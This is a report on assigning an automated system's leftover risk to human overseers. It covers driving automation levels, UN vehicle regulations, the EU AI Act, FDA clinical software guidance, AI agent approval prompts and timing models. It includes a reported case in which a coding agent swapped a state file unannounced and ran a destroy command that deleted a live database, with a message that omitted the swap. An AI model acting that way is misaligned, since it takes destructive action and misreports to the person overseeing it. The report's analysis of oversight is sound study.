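# Assigning an AI system's hardest cases to human overseers, and testing whether people can handle them

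## How a system's limits become a human task

Human oversight is the supervision of an automated system by a person who can change what the system does or limit its effects. Engineers turn to it when a system handles most situations well and some badly. They build safeguards into the machine and assign the residual risk, which is the risk that remains despite those safeguards, to an overseer such as a driver, a nurse, a pilot or the user of a software agent. The specification describes, in varying detail, the overseer's assigned role, meaning what this person must notice, decide and do, and by when. Where that role begins depends on the system's operating limits, the conditions within which its makers designed it to work (in driving, the operational design domain).

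Suppose a car steers and brakes by itself on motorways, and roadworks close its lane 300 metres ahead. This is outside the car's operating limits, so it sounds a takeover request, a signal telling the driver to resume control. At 108 kilometres an hour the car covers 30 metres a second, so it would reach the barrier in ten seconds, and braking or changing lane would stop helping some time before that. By then the driver has to look up, work out why the signal sounded, check the next lane and steer. The time available, which driving researchers call the time budget, runs from the first sign or alert an overseer could perceive to the last moment when intervening can still prevent harm. The time required is how long the overseer needs to notice, understand, decide and act, plus the time the action takes to have its effect. A driver who needs twelve seconds would hit the barrier, but some cars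 have a machine fallback, a safe state such as a controlled stop that the system reaches by itself if nobody responds.

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a case at a hospital in Henderson, Nevada, where an electronic system flagged sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in an elderly woman who had just arrived by ambulance with dangerously low blood pressure. Hospital protocol required intravenous fluids after the alert, so the charge nurse told a nurse named Adam Hart to give them. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the patient's collarbone and objected that her kidneys could not handle the fluid, which might collect in her lungs. The charge nurse cited the alert and repeated the order, but Hart refused. A physician overheard the argument and ordered dopamine instead, which raised the patient's blood pressure without adding fluid.

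The system left staff to notice that a standard response did not suit this patient and to stop it before too much fluid had gone in. A hospital spokesperson would not discuss the case but said that AI "supports, not supersedes" the judgment of its care teams. By Hart's account, his judgment was sound but had little effect until a doctor happened to be close enough to hear him.

The third case involves a software agent and comes from Alexey Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*. In February 2026, Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a website to Amazon's cloud. The agent worked through Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes servers, networks and databases using a stored record of what already exists. That record was on Grigorev's old computer, so Terraform started building everything a second time. He noticed the long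 list of new resources, stopped the agent and told it to delete the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old record across and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent replaced the current record with the old one, which he did not notice. It then printed a message saying that it would run "terraform destroy" because that would be cleaner and simpler than removing the duplicates by other means.

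This looked logical to him, and he let it run. But the record now described his live course platform, so the command deleted the platform, including a database holding two and a half years of students' work and its automated backups. He could do little once the deletion had started. Amazon's support staff found a surviving copy and restored it 24 hours later. Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake began the evening's events, but the command was so destructive because the record had been swapped, which the message he had to judge did not mention.

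### Monitoring, responding and approving

An agent that states its next command before running it can be mistaken for one that waits for approval. Grigorev's timeline describes an "auto-approve" command, so Terraform did not wait for his approval, and his only protection was to interrupt in time. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) reproduces a scale of automation by the engineer Thomas Sheridan that shows the difference. At level five, the computer acts only if the person approves. At level six, the person has a limited time to veto the action, so doing nothing permits it instead of stopping it. At level seven, the computer acts first and informs the person afterwards.

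A person who monitors a system continuously has to notice problems without being alerted to them, and people do this poorly when problems are rare. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happened. She concluded that watching for unlikely faults is humanly impossible and that an automatic alarm has to do it. Somebody must then notice when the alarm fails. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not solve this either, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

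With an alarm in place, the overseer's job is to respond to escalations, in which the system hands a case or a proposed action to a person for decision. The overseer may do other things until one arrives, but must then switch attention and reconstruct the situation quickly. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025) reports how one expert working group imagined this for driverless fleets. A remote overseer would not watch the vehicles continuously. The vehicles would escalate critical situations, interrupting whatever the overseer was doing, but would handle time-critical decisions themselves. The group wanted each request to include the vehicle's location, the reason for the request and the possible courses of action.

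People can respond to a system's request much faster when the system has already diagnosed the problem and chosen the action. For example, the collision-avoidance system in airliners gives pilots an instruction such as "climb", and Inagaki notes that pilots are supposed to begin the manoeuvre within five seconds. A bare takeover request in a car leaves the driver to work out both what is wrong and what to do.

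People who approve actions in advance are under less time pressure, because the action waits for their answer, but the repetition is a strain. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, list what users must do to answer an agent's prompt properly: judge the step as an expert in the task would, anticipate unintended outcomes, and keep track of the agent's plan and what it has already done. Users do this many times over while pursuing their own goals with the same tool. Nearly all the requests are harmless, and users scrutinize them less as they answer more of them, a decline known as approval fatigue. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking even when it is wrong, can affect any decision, including the first.

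Many products mix these roles. A driver may have to watch the road throughout and also respond to a takeover request. Which of these duties the driver has depends partly on the law and on where the system falls in the industry's levels of driving automation.

### What automation does to the person who remains

Bainbridge's paper is the classic account of why such roles work badly. She wrote about process plants, with examples from the flight deck. She observed that designers may see the human operator as unreliable and inefficient, and try to remove the operator from the system by automating what they can. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate", and designers often give little thought to supporting the person who must do them.

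The problem grows over time. Manual skill fades without use, starting with fine timing, so a once-experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner. Such operators can make the process swing above and below its target, and they cannot easily tell whether the plant or their last correction is at fault. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, because people recall best what they use often, and classroom teaching without practice does not replace it. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

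Even a skilled operator needs a current picture of the process. Manual operators, she noted, might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator responding to an alarm has no time for this and must act on minimal information. A takeover also usually happens because something has gone wrong, so the operator needs to be more skilled and have a lighter workload than average. Automatic control can make matters worse by compensating for a developing fault, which hides the trend until it is beyond control.

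Bainbridge called checking the computer's decisions an impossible task for the operator. If a company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, a person cannot verify its decisions in real time. The operator can at best judge whether they look acceptable, and it is unclear on what basis if human judgment was inadequate to begin with.

Her recommendations left a role for people in the control room and depended largely on how quickly a failure had to be handled. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. Where the process can be left for several minutes, an operator can work out what is happening and do it by hand. Failures that unfold within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and if that is impossible and failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the process. She ended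 by remarking that people working without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers.

Bainbridge's paper bases its argument on other people's studies and contains no measurements of its own. It is unclear how far the argument applies beyond plants and cockpits. Mitchell and colleagues apply it to AI agents and argue that extended use weakens the abilities that oversight needs, though they describe the evidence for agents as still emerging, and some of it consists of users' own reports. The analogy needs some adjustment, because Bainbridge's operator watched displays on which almost nothing happened, while the user of an agent faces more plans, commands and explanations than anyone can read at the speed they appear. In both cases, the person ends up without an up-to-date understanding of the system.

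### Allocating what is left over

This worry predates Bainbridge. In 1951, a group led by the psychologist Paul Fitts produced a report on air traffic control, now remembered mainly for its list of eleven statements about what people do better than machines and what machines do better than people. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reread the full report and found that it already contained most of the later criticism of automation. Fitts's group urged "great caution" in assuming that people can monitor complex automatic machines and take over when they break down. The group also warned that pilots who rely on the autopilot may lose skill in manual flying, and that nobody can make intelligent decisions in an emergency without having understood the traffic picture for a short time beforehand.

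In practice, designers often followed a cruder rule. In leftover allocation, as Inagaki describes it, they automate every function they can and assign people the functions for which no technology exists. In economic allocation, they also assign people the functions that cost more to automate than to staff. Designers can follow either rule without considering what people are like. An operator may not even know whether a given function is theirs or the machine's.

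Assigning the leftover cases to people still has some merit, because people improvise better than most machines and these cases often require improvisation. De Winter and Dodou defend the Fitts list on similar grounds, arguing that performance is the main reason to automate and that it makes no sense to automate what a machine does worse. They also quote a paradox from the psychologist James Reason. If designers can describe a task exactly, a machine should do it; if they cannot, it falls to the "ill-defined flexibility of a human being". A leftover role therefore tends to consist of cases that its designers could not describe, so they can name the overseer in a specification but will struggle to specify what the overseer must do.

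### Conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) offer a more exact way to judge whether naming an overseer is enough. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

- **Causal power** is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work is only a pseudo-option, and so is an objection that the organisation ignores by default.
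- **Epistemic access** is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including which action would reduce the risk. It need not be complete.
- **Self-control** is the ability to decide on a course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion can remove it, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- **Fitting intentions** means wanting to reduce the risk, with due regard for other interests. An overseer who must file a report after every override may stop overriding.

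Judged by these conditions, the three cases have different weak points. Grigorev could have stopped the agent and had every reason to protect his own database, but he lacked the one fact that mattered. Hart had the necessary information and the will to act, but too little power. The driver in the roadworks example has a working steering wheel and certainly wants to survive, but may not understand the scene before the car reaches the barrier.

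Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough in a given setting. They treat time pressure as an inhibitor rather than as one of their four conditions. It can undercut knowledge when a warning leaves only seconds, and power when the option to override disappears before anyone can use it. That is reasonable as philosophy, but for testing a role, time should be a separate condition, and it is the one examined most closely here. An overseer who meets all four conditions a minute after an alert cannot prevent harm that occurred at twenty seconds. Designers can also partly control the time available and researchers can measure it, both of which are harder to do with intentions.

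### Should and can

A specification that relies on an overseer contains two claims, often in one sentence. The first is that a certain person should be responsible for the residual risk, and the second, which may only be implied, is that this person can do the task. A legislator, an employer or a manufacturer, through its terms of use, can decide who should be responsible, and may have good reasons for the choice, such as wanting someone to answer to the people affected. But they can't decide whether that person is able to do the task, because that is a question of fact about people, equipment and time.

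Sterz and colleagues define moral responsibility as requiring power, knowledge and self-control. A driver who could not have understood the situation and acted in time is therefore not morally responsible, on their account, for failing to prevent a collision, regardless of the manual's instructions. Sterz and colleagues caution against applying their definition to the law, where responsibility has many meanings. An overseer may therefore face legal blame for a failure that nobody in the same position could have prevented.

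Mitchell and colleagues observe that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but contain little about whether they can realistically do it at each decision point. In *Augmented Cognition Requires a Psychologically Sound Human Role*, Zinsli, Kalt and colleagues (2026) argue that some assigned roles are impossible to perform even with a good interface, so the human role should be settled before anyone designs the interface. They also claim that people are not suited to supervising AI at all, which is too strong. Hart caught a bad recommendation, and Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which operators successfully identified the errors of automated systems. People can perform some oversight roles and not others, and readers cannot tell which from the wording of a specification.

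This report considers a human task achievable if representative overseers, in real working conditions, perform it correctly and in time at a stated rate. A test on the engineers who built the system doesn't meet this standard because they aren't representative, and neither does a test on alert volunteers who know that a failure is coming, because overseers don't normally work under those conditions. The rate is the hardest part to supply because it requires counting failures as well as successes. Hart's refusal is one success, but nobody has counted how often nurses in the same position gave the fluids as told.

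## What rules and product documents ask of the overseer

A specification does at least define the overseer's task. A complete one would state what the overseer must detect, what warning will come, how long the overseer then has, and what the system does if nobody responds. Recent rules and manuals differ greatly in how much of this they include. UN car regulations give many times in seconds. The European Union's AI Act gives none, and US guidance on clinical software depends on whether a clinician has time to think but doesn't define how much time that is.

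### Levels of driving automation

Most discussions of automated cars use the levels in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018), a document from the engineers' association SAE International that is also known as J3016. The levels run from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, full automation, and depend on who does two jobs. One is the dynamic driving task, which means steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what happens there. The other is fallback, which begins when the system fails or the car leaves its operating limits. The driver or the system must then either drive on or bring the car to a low-risk state, usually a stop. A 2021 revision kept the same division of work between driver and system.

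At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, while the driver watches the road, supervises the system and deals with its failures. At Level 3, the system does the whole driving task within its operating limits, including watching the road, so the person in the driver's seat may do something else but has to take over on request. At Level 4, the system also handles fallback, so nobody in the car has to respond. SAE International notes that a system able to drive is not necessarily able to perform fallback. Some Level 3 cars may stop by themselves when there is a clear hard shoulder beside them but not when there isn't one, so the Level 3 label alone does not guarantee that the system will perform fallback.

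The levels describe the roles that the driver and the system are designed to have, not how well either performs them. A car that drifts out of its lane on every tight bend and one that crosses a city for weeks without a mistake are both Level 2 if their makers designed them for a driver who watches the road. SAE International defines a role as what a person is expected to do under the system's design, whatever that person actually does. Its example is a driver using adaptive cruise control who stops monitoring the road and "still has the role of driver, even while s/he is neglecting it".

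Philip Koopman, who works on automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, has criticised the levels for years. He argues that they are based on the system's engineering, while the public needs to know what the driver must do and who is responsible for safety. J3016 does not require a Level 2 car to check that its driver is watching, and an unsafe car can fit its definitions. Koopman would instead sort vehicles by the person's job, into those that assist a driver, those that a driver supervises, those that need no supervision and those under test.

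J3016 is a taxonomy and not a safety standard, as its defenders usually reply. Its stated aim is to be "descriptive and informative rather than normative", and it imposes no requirements on anyone. That is a fair defence, but Koopman's practical point still holds. People who write laws and advertisements can easily treat "Level 2" as meaning that a driver is supervising the car, when it only means that a driver is supposed to be.

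### The ten-second rule

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum that writes the technical regulations many countries use to approve new vehicles. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, the kind of system that carmakers have sold as Level 3. Drivers can use them only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The original text limited the systems to 60 kilometres an hour, and the amended text allows up to 130.

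While the system is active, it must manage all situations, including failures, and the driver does not have to watch the road. The driver's role begins with a takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand. The request combines a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both, and it must become more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than ten seconds after the request unless there is a severe failure. It switches on its hazard lights, brakes gently (normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared) and stops, either in its own lane or, if it can change lanes, in a safer place such as the hard shoulder.

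The ten seconds are the shortest time the car must wait for the driver to take over before it begins to stop by itself. The system keeps driving throughout, so this is not the time a driver has to prevent a crash. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the car must make its request early enough to stop before the event if the driver doesn't take over. At 108 kilometres an hour, the car travels 300 metres in ten seconds and needs another 112 to brake to a stop, so if it holds its speed while it waits, it must make the request more than 410 metres ahead.

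Roadworks count as an unplanned event, so the car must make the request as soon as it detects them, which may leave the driver very little time. At 108 kilometres an hour, the regulation's minimum detection range works out at 106 metres, which the car covers in three and a half seconds. But the detection ranges assume that the car itself brakes at 5 metres per second squared, which would stop it in 90 metres, and it must brake harder if a collision is imminent. A driver who needed twelve seconds, as in the earlier roadworks example, should therefore find the car slowing down or already stationary in front of the barrier.

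A severe failure of the system or the vehicle, such as a loss of power or brakes, makes the driver's task harder and may be when the car most needs a driver. The car may then begin its stopping manoeuvre immediately, without the ten-second wait. UNECE accepts that the system may no longer meet the regulation's requirements after such a failure and asks only that it "aim at" a safe handover.

The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available. The driver must be in the seat with the belt fastened and must have shown at least two signs of being available, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise the car gives a warning, and if the driver doesn't respond within 15 seconds, it asks the driver to take over. A driver who loses consciousness could therefore remain at the wheel for 55 seconds or slightly longer before the car begins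 to stop. That delay is acceptable if the car can drive itself in the meantime.

A driver can complete the handover by taking hold of the wheel while the car confirms that the driver is attentive, using either gaze towards the road ahead or the mirrors, or head movement directed towards driving. These signs show that the driver is looking, but not that the driver has understood the traffic. The regulation requires "sufficient time" for a safe transition, and researchers' measurements of how long drivers need vary widely. Cars must also record every transition demand, its cause and every minimum risk manoeuvre, so manufacturers or authorities with access to the records could count how often drivers fail to respond.

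### Supervised driving

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers driver control assistance systems, which it treats as Level 2. The driver remains responsible throughout and has to notice anything the system gets wrong. The system must "aim to" detect when it has reached its limits. UNECE reserves "aim to" for requirements a system may not always be able to meet. If the system detects a limit ahead, it must inform the driver with "appropriate lead time", which the regulation does not define in seconds. Manufacturers must also document the limits their system cannot detect, for which the driver cannot expect a warning, and justify why these do not make the system unsafe.

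The regulation is much more exact about the driver's attention. The table adds up the latest times the original 2024 text allows, counted from when the driver looks away from the road or lets go of the wheel. Manufacturers may act sooner.

| Response by the car | Driver looks away | Driver lets go of the wheel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First request | 5 s | 5 s (10 s if the driver is watching the road) |
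| Stronger request | 8 s | 15 s (20 s) |
| Instruction to take direct control | 13 s | no separate limit |
| Start of a safe stop | 18 s | 25 s (30 s) |

At 108 kilometres an hour, a car can travel 150 metres before it has to react to a driver who is looking away, and 540 metres before it must begin to stop. These steps respond to inattention, not to danger on the road, so they would not alert a driver who is looking straight ahead but hasn't realised that the system has failed to recognise a stationary lorry. The car must also have automatic emergency braking, which may help, but the regulation still relies on the driver to notice such a failure.

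UNECE acknowledges these weaknesses in the introduction, warning that the better a system is, the more likely drivers are to trust it and the less they will supervise it. It also says that monitoring systems cannot directly detect when a driver's mind is elsewhere, and that no approval authority can guarantee that drivers read and understand the information they receive. A car may not always obey every country's traffic rules during its manoeuvres, but the driver's continued involvement is "deemed to compensate for this". That wording assigns responsibility for the remaining errors without providing evidence that drivers will catch them.

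Later amendments let drivers take their hands off the wheel more often but require more judgment from them. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) records an adopted proposal that allows cars to start manoeuvres themselves and to skip requests to hold the wheel. BMW then became the first manufacturer in Germany to win approval for a hands-off system under the regulation, according to Robotics & Automation News (2025). In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed further changes. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026) reports that these let a car overtake without the driver's confirmation, with the driver's hands off the wheel on motorways and on it elsewhere. The 2024 text already called for the driver to have at least three seconds' notice of such a manoeuvre "where possible". In that time, the driver has to check the mirrors, judge whether the gap is safe and,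 if necessary, stop the car from changing lanes.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, objects that these drivers keep full legal responsibility while doing a task that people do badly. It argues that looking at the road does not prove that a driver is ready to act, and UNECE's introduction makes the same point. According to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules, Norway's representative welcomed the improvements to driver monitoring but thought that hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres might bring assistance systems too close to automated driving.

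### The withdrawal from Level 3

The market has meanwhile moved towards systems that drivers must supervise. Mercedes and BMW each sold a Level 3 option in Germany but removed it from the 2026 versions of their flagship saloons. Mercedes introduced Drive Pilot in 2022 and by the end of 2024 had approval for speeds up to 95 kilometres an hour. BMW introduced Personal Pilot L3 in March 2024. It worked up to 60 kilometres an hour and cost 6,000 euros. In slow motorway traffic, drivers could legally read a book or watch a film.

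BMW attributed its decision to limited benefit for customers and weak demand, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*, which also reports a lack of interest among Mercedes buyers. Mercedes told WardsAuto that it made the change in the United States because of the regulatory environment and the option's value to customers. Companies there have to certify Level 3 state by state, and Drive Pilot worked only in California and Nevada, at up to 40 miles an hour. The expensive sensors were also a factor. Neither company is reported to have said that drivers were bad at taking over, so the withdrawal is not evidence of how well they do it. Mercedes still plans a Level 3 system for speeds of up to 81 miles an hour.

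BMW and Mercedes now offer what the industry calls "Level 2+" or "Level 2++", names that do not appear in J3016. BMW's motorway assistant costs 1,450 euros as part of a package in the iX3 and works at up to 130 kilometres an hour. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel, but they must stay attentive throughout and be ready to steer. The car begins a lane change when they look into the side mirror. The Mercedes system also drives through city traffic, but WardsAuto notes that it lacks the full backup systems that would keep a Level 3 car working after a fault. Mercedes would mainly have to add redundant steering, brakes and power supply to reach Level 3.

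For the driver, this is a different job and probably a harder one. The Level 3 driver responded to a signal at low speed and in most cases had at least ten seconds to do so, with a machine fallback if no response came. The Level 2 driver must monitor continuously at speeds that can be twice as high or more, cannot count on a signal before the system makes an error, and may have only the time it takes to reach the obstacle. Bainbridge's point about vigilance applies here, because the better these systems work, the fewer errors the driver sees. The two jobs look alike from outside, with a person behind a wheel that turns by itself, so a buyer could reasonably assume that the newer, faster system is the more automated one.

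Regulators have also prepared for cars with no such role. In June 2026, the UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, which set common safety requirements and a shared method of validation (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as UN Regulation 185, cover vehicles from small passenger models to heavy lorries. The forum amended about ninety older regulations at the same time, partly to accommodate vehicles without traditional driver controls (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*). Passengers cannot take over a vehicle that has no steering wheel, so the manufacturer has to build the fallback into the machine or give part of the task to somebody elsewhere, such as a remote operator.

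### Human oversight in the AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, applies its strictest requirements to high-risk systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. Paragraph 1 of *Article 14*, which covers human oversight, requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use (European Commission text, consolidated to July 2026).

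Paragraph 2 comes close to a legal definition of assigning residual risk to a person. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, "in particular where such risks persist despite the application of other requirements". Those requirements include risk management, data quality, accuracy and robustness. The overseer is therefore meant to deal especially with risks that engineering has not removed, much as in leftover allocation.

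Paragraph 4 requires the provider to enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's capacities and limitations, detect anomalies and unexpected performance, interpret the output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. This covers most of what Sterz and colleagues call causal power and epistemic access. But Article 14 does not guarantee overseers a warning or a minimum time to respond, and it does not require the system to reach a safe state by itself if nobody presses the button. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, because a person can know about the bias and still give in to it.

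The article is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as a camera system matching a face to a list. At least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. This requirement doesn't apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The second person may also add less protection than the first, since two people looking at the same convincing image may make the same mistake.

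Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Deployers must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and suspend its use if they have reason to think that it presents a serious enough risk. If such a law had applied in Nevada, Hart's employer would have had difficulty meeting the requirement on authority. The article doesn't list time as a requirement, although "support" arguably includes a workload that leaves enough time for oversight.

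These articles allow two readings. On the weaker one, a provider complies by supplying an interface, a manual and a stop button, and a deployer complies by training and naming an overseer. On the stronger one, the provider must ensure that the system is in fact "effectively overseen", the phrase used in Article 14(1), and Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the risks. The stronger reading fits the text better, because the word "effectively" would otherwise add nothing. It would also require somebody to test whether overseers can do the job. Article 14 provides no method or success rate for such a test.

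The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties, but a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as machinery and medical devices.

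### When a clinician has no time to check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that advises clinicians if it counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with ordinary medical information, and must support a professional's decision without directing it. The fourth criterion makes the exemption depend partly on the clinician acting as a check, because it requires that the professional be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software.

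FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 6 January and reissued with a small correction on 29 January, explains how the agency applies these criteria. Software for a critical, time-sensitive task fails the fourth criterion because FDA considers the clinician "unlikely to have sufficient time" to review the basis of the recommendation. The guidance adds that automation bias increases in urgent situations for the same reason. This bias includes both following bad advice and failing to act because no advice came.

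The previous version, from 2022, discussed urgency under the third criterion. *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, concludes that the agency's overall approach to urgent decisions has not changed. Moving urgency to the fourth criterion still has a practical effect. FDA now chooses not to enforce its rules against software that fails only the third criterion, because it gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. Urgent software doesn't qualify because it also fails the fourth. For example, a program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease can escape enforcement, but FDA still oversees one that predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours.

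FDA also counts software as a regulated device if it detects sepsis from a patient's information and raises an alarm. Hart's hospital used an alert of this general kind. FDA can require evidence that such a product is safe and effective, but regulation does not give a nurse more time with a patient. The guidance also does not address a hospital's own protocol, which in Hart's case had turned the alert into an order for fluids.

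This is still a better way to reason than deeming somebody responsible. FDA asks whether a clinician could plausibly do the checking, and if there is too little time, it does not accept the clinician's review as grounds for exemption. But its way of establishing how much time there is is weak. The guidance does not define "time-critical", and in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a public session in March, an official explained that software predicting harm within 24 hours is not necessarily ruled out for exemption. In the guidance's examples of exempt software, the clinician "is expected to have sufficient time and training", which assumes conditions in hospitals rather than measuring them. Developers may need usability tests to show that clinicians can review a recommendation, but the official said the agency had no specific recommendations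 on how to design them.

For exempt software, FDA recommends telling clinicians what data went into a recommendation, how the developer built and validated the algorithm, and what information is missing for the patient. It also recommends putting the most relevant details first to avoid overload. FDA sets no deadline for clinicians to review this information and no fallback if they don't. A doctor can accept a recommendation without opening the explanation, and the software would still qualify for the exemption as long as the explanation was adequate.

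### Instructions to users of AI agents

Software agents have no equivalent of the UN's vehicle regulations, so their developers largely write the user's role themselves, in help pages and safety notes that they revise often. Anthropic's 2025 security documentation for Claude Code, the agent that Grigorev used, described a system that could read files by default but needed permission to edit them or run most commands. Users could approve an action once or allow it automatically from then on. The documentation made them responsible for checking that proposed code and commands were safe before approving them. It also recommended pre-approving safe, frequently used commands to reduce what it called prompt fatigue.

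OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) described a different division of work for an agent that used a web browser. The user took over to enter passwords and payment details, and approved significant actions such as placing an order or sending an email. On sensitive sites, including email, the user had to watch the agent work. According to the accompanying system card, the agent would pause if the user became inactive or left the page. Google's 2025 documentation for its Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model was for developers of such agents. The model could mark a proposed action as needing confirmation, and the developer's program then had to ask the user. Google advised close supervision for important tasks and warned against using the model where serious errors could not be corrected.

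These roles require different knowledge: most people can tell whether an online order contains the right items, but judging a command that changes a server takes some expertise. The products also differ in what triggers an escalation. Claude Code's permission rules depended largely on the type of action, whereas Operator and Gemini relied at least partly on the model to recognise that an action was significant or risky. If the model mistakes a risky step for a harmless one, the user never receives the request and cannot guard against the mistake.

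None of the three sets a deadline for approvals. If the user doesn't answer a request, the agent doesn't take the action. This fallback has almost no downside, but a car on a motorway has no equivalent. Watching the agent leaves less room for error, because it continues at its own pace and the user has to spot a wrong click before it takes effect. Operator's pause protected against an absent user, but not against one who was present and missed the error. The rules for supervised driving have the same gap.

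Requiring approval removes the time pressure only for users who keep it switched on, and it doesn't supply missing information. If Grigorev's agent had waited for his approval, he could have studied the command for an hour without learning that the record had changed.

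## Models of time, difficulty and workload

Grigorev lacked information, but other overseers run out of time, get cases that are too hard, or get too many cases at once. Before anyone builds a simulator or recruits a test driver, simple models of these problems can show that a role is beyond what people can do. They are less useful for showing that people can do it, since their results depend on inputs that someone must measure first.

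### How often a person is too late

*Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 2022, describes a method for estimating how often the crew of a nuclear power station will fail at a task. The method divides the crew's work into detecting a problem, understanding it, deciding what to do and doing it, plus coordination where several teams are involved. A crew may start cooling a reactor quickly but wait much longer for it to reach the temperature and pressure that count as success, and the NRC includes the whole wait in the time required.

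A driver's response to a takeover request divides into the same steps. None of them takes the same time on every occasion, and the time available varies too. The useful quantity is therefore how often one exceeds the other:

P(late) = P(time required > time available)

Suppose the earlier car, which is 300 metres from a barrier and travelling at 108 kilometres an hour, has no machine fallback. If it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 90 metres to stop, so the driver must start braking within the first 210 metres, which the car covers in seven seconds. Those seven seconds already exclude the braking time, so adding it to the time required would count it twice.

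Suppose the time from the signal to a driver's first pressure on the brake follows a lognormal distribution with a median of 2.5 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.5. The logarithms of the times then follow a bell curve, so most responses are fairly quick but a few are very slow. The mean is 2.8 seconds, but about one driver in fifty would take more than seven seconds and brake too late.

Now suppose the signal sounds only 210 metres from the barrier, which leaves four seconds. That is more than a second longer than the mean response time, but only 0.94 standard deviations above the median on the logarithmic scale, so about 17% of responses take longer. The actual distribution has to come from experiments with real drivers, but the mean will be misleading in this way for any distribution with a long tail.

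NRC recommends a lognormal distribution for the time required because most crews finish near the median while a few take far longer. Its software does not accept a single number for the time required. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory compared the lognormal with three other distributions on recorded completion times and found it fitted best. For actions in the control room, the laboratory proposed a log standard deviation of 0.28, which implies that the slowest 5% of crews take at least 1.6 times the median.

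NRC accepts a single value for the time available, although this makes the role look safer than it is. In NRC's example, half of the crews finish within 20 minutes and 95% within 24, while the time available has a median of 30 minutes and a 95th percentile of 35. The probability that a crew finishes too late is 0.29%. Fixing the time available at 30 minutes lowers this to 0.013%. Letting the time available vary, but with a Weibull distribution, which has a longer tail of short times, raises it to 2.5%.

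Very small estimated probabilities of lateness are therefore doubtful, because they depend on rare slow crews and rare short deadlines, for which there is seldom much data. The assumed spread matters even more. With a log standard deviation of 0.28, crews with the same 20-minute median would be late about 7% of the time even if they always had 30 minutes. The calculation can also be used for fast processes, and NRC has applied it to a confined-space scenario with 60 seconds available.

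An overseer who responds in time may still do the wrong thing. NRC combines the two kinds of failure like this:

P(error) = 1 − (1 − P(late)) × (1 − P(wrong when in time))

Suppose that 10% of the drivers who respond within four seconds swerve into an occupied lane. The probability of failure is then 1 − 0.83 × 0.90, or about a quarter. NRC calculates lateness for people working at a normal pace and counts time pressure separately, as a cause of mistakes. Shortening the time available can therefore make more people late and also cause more mistakes among those who respond in time. An experiment that reports only reaction times leaves out these mistakes.

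### Why the deferred cases are harder

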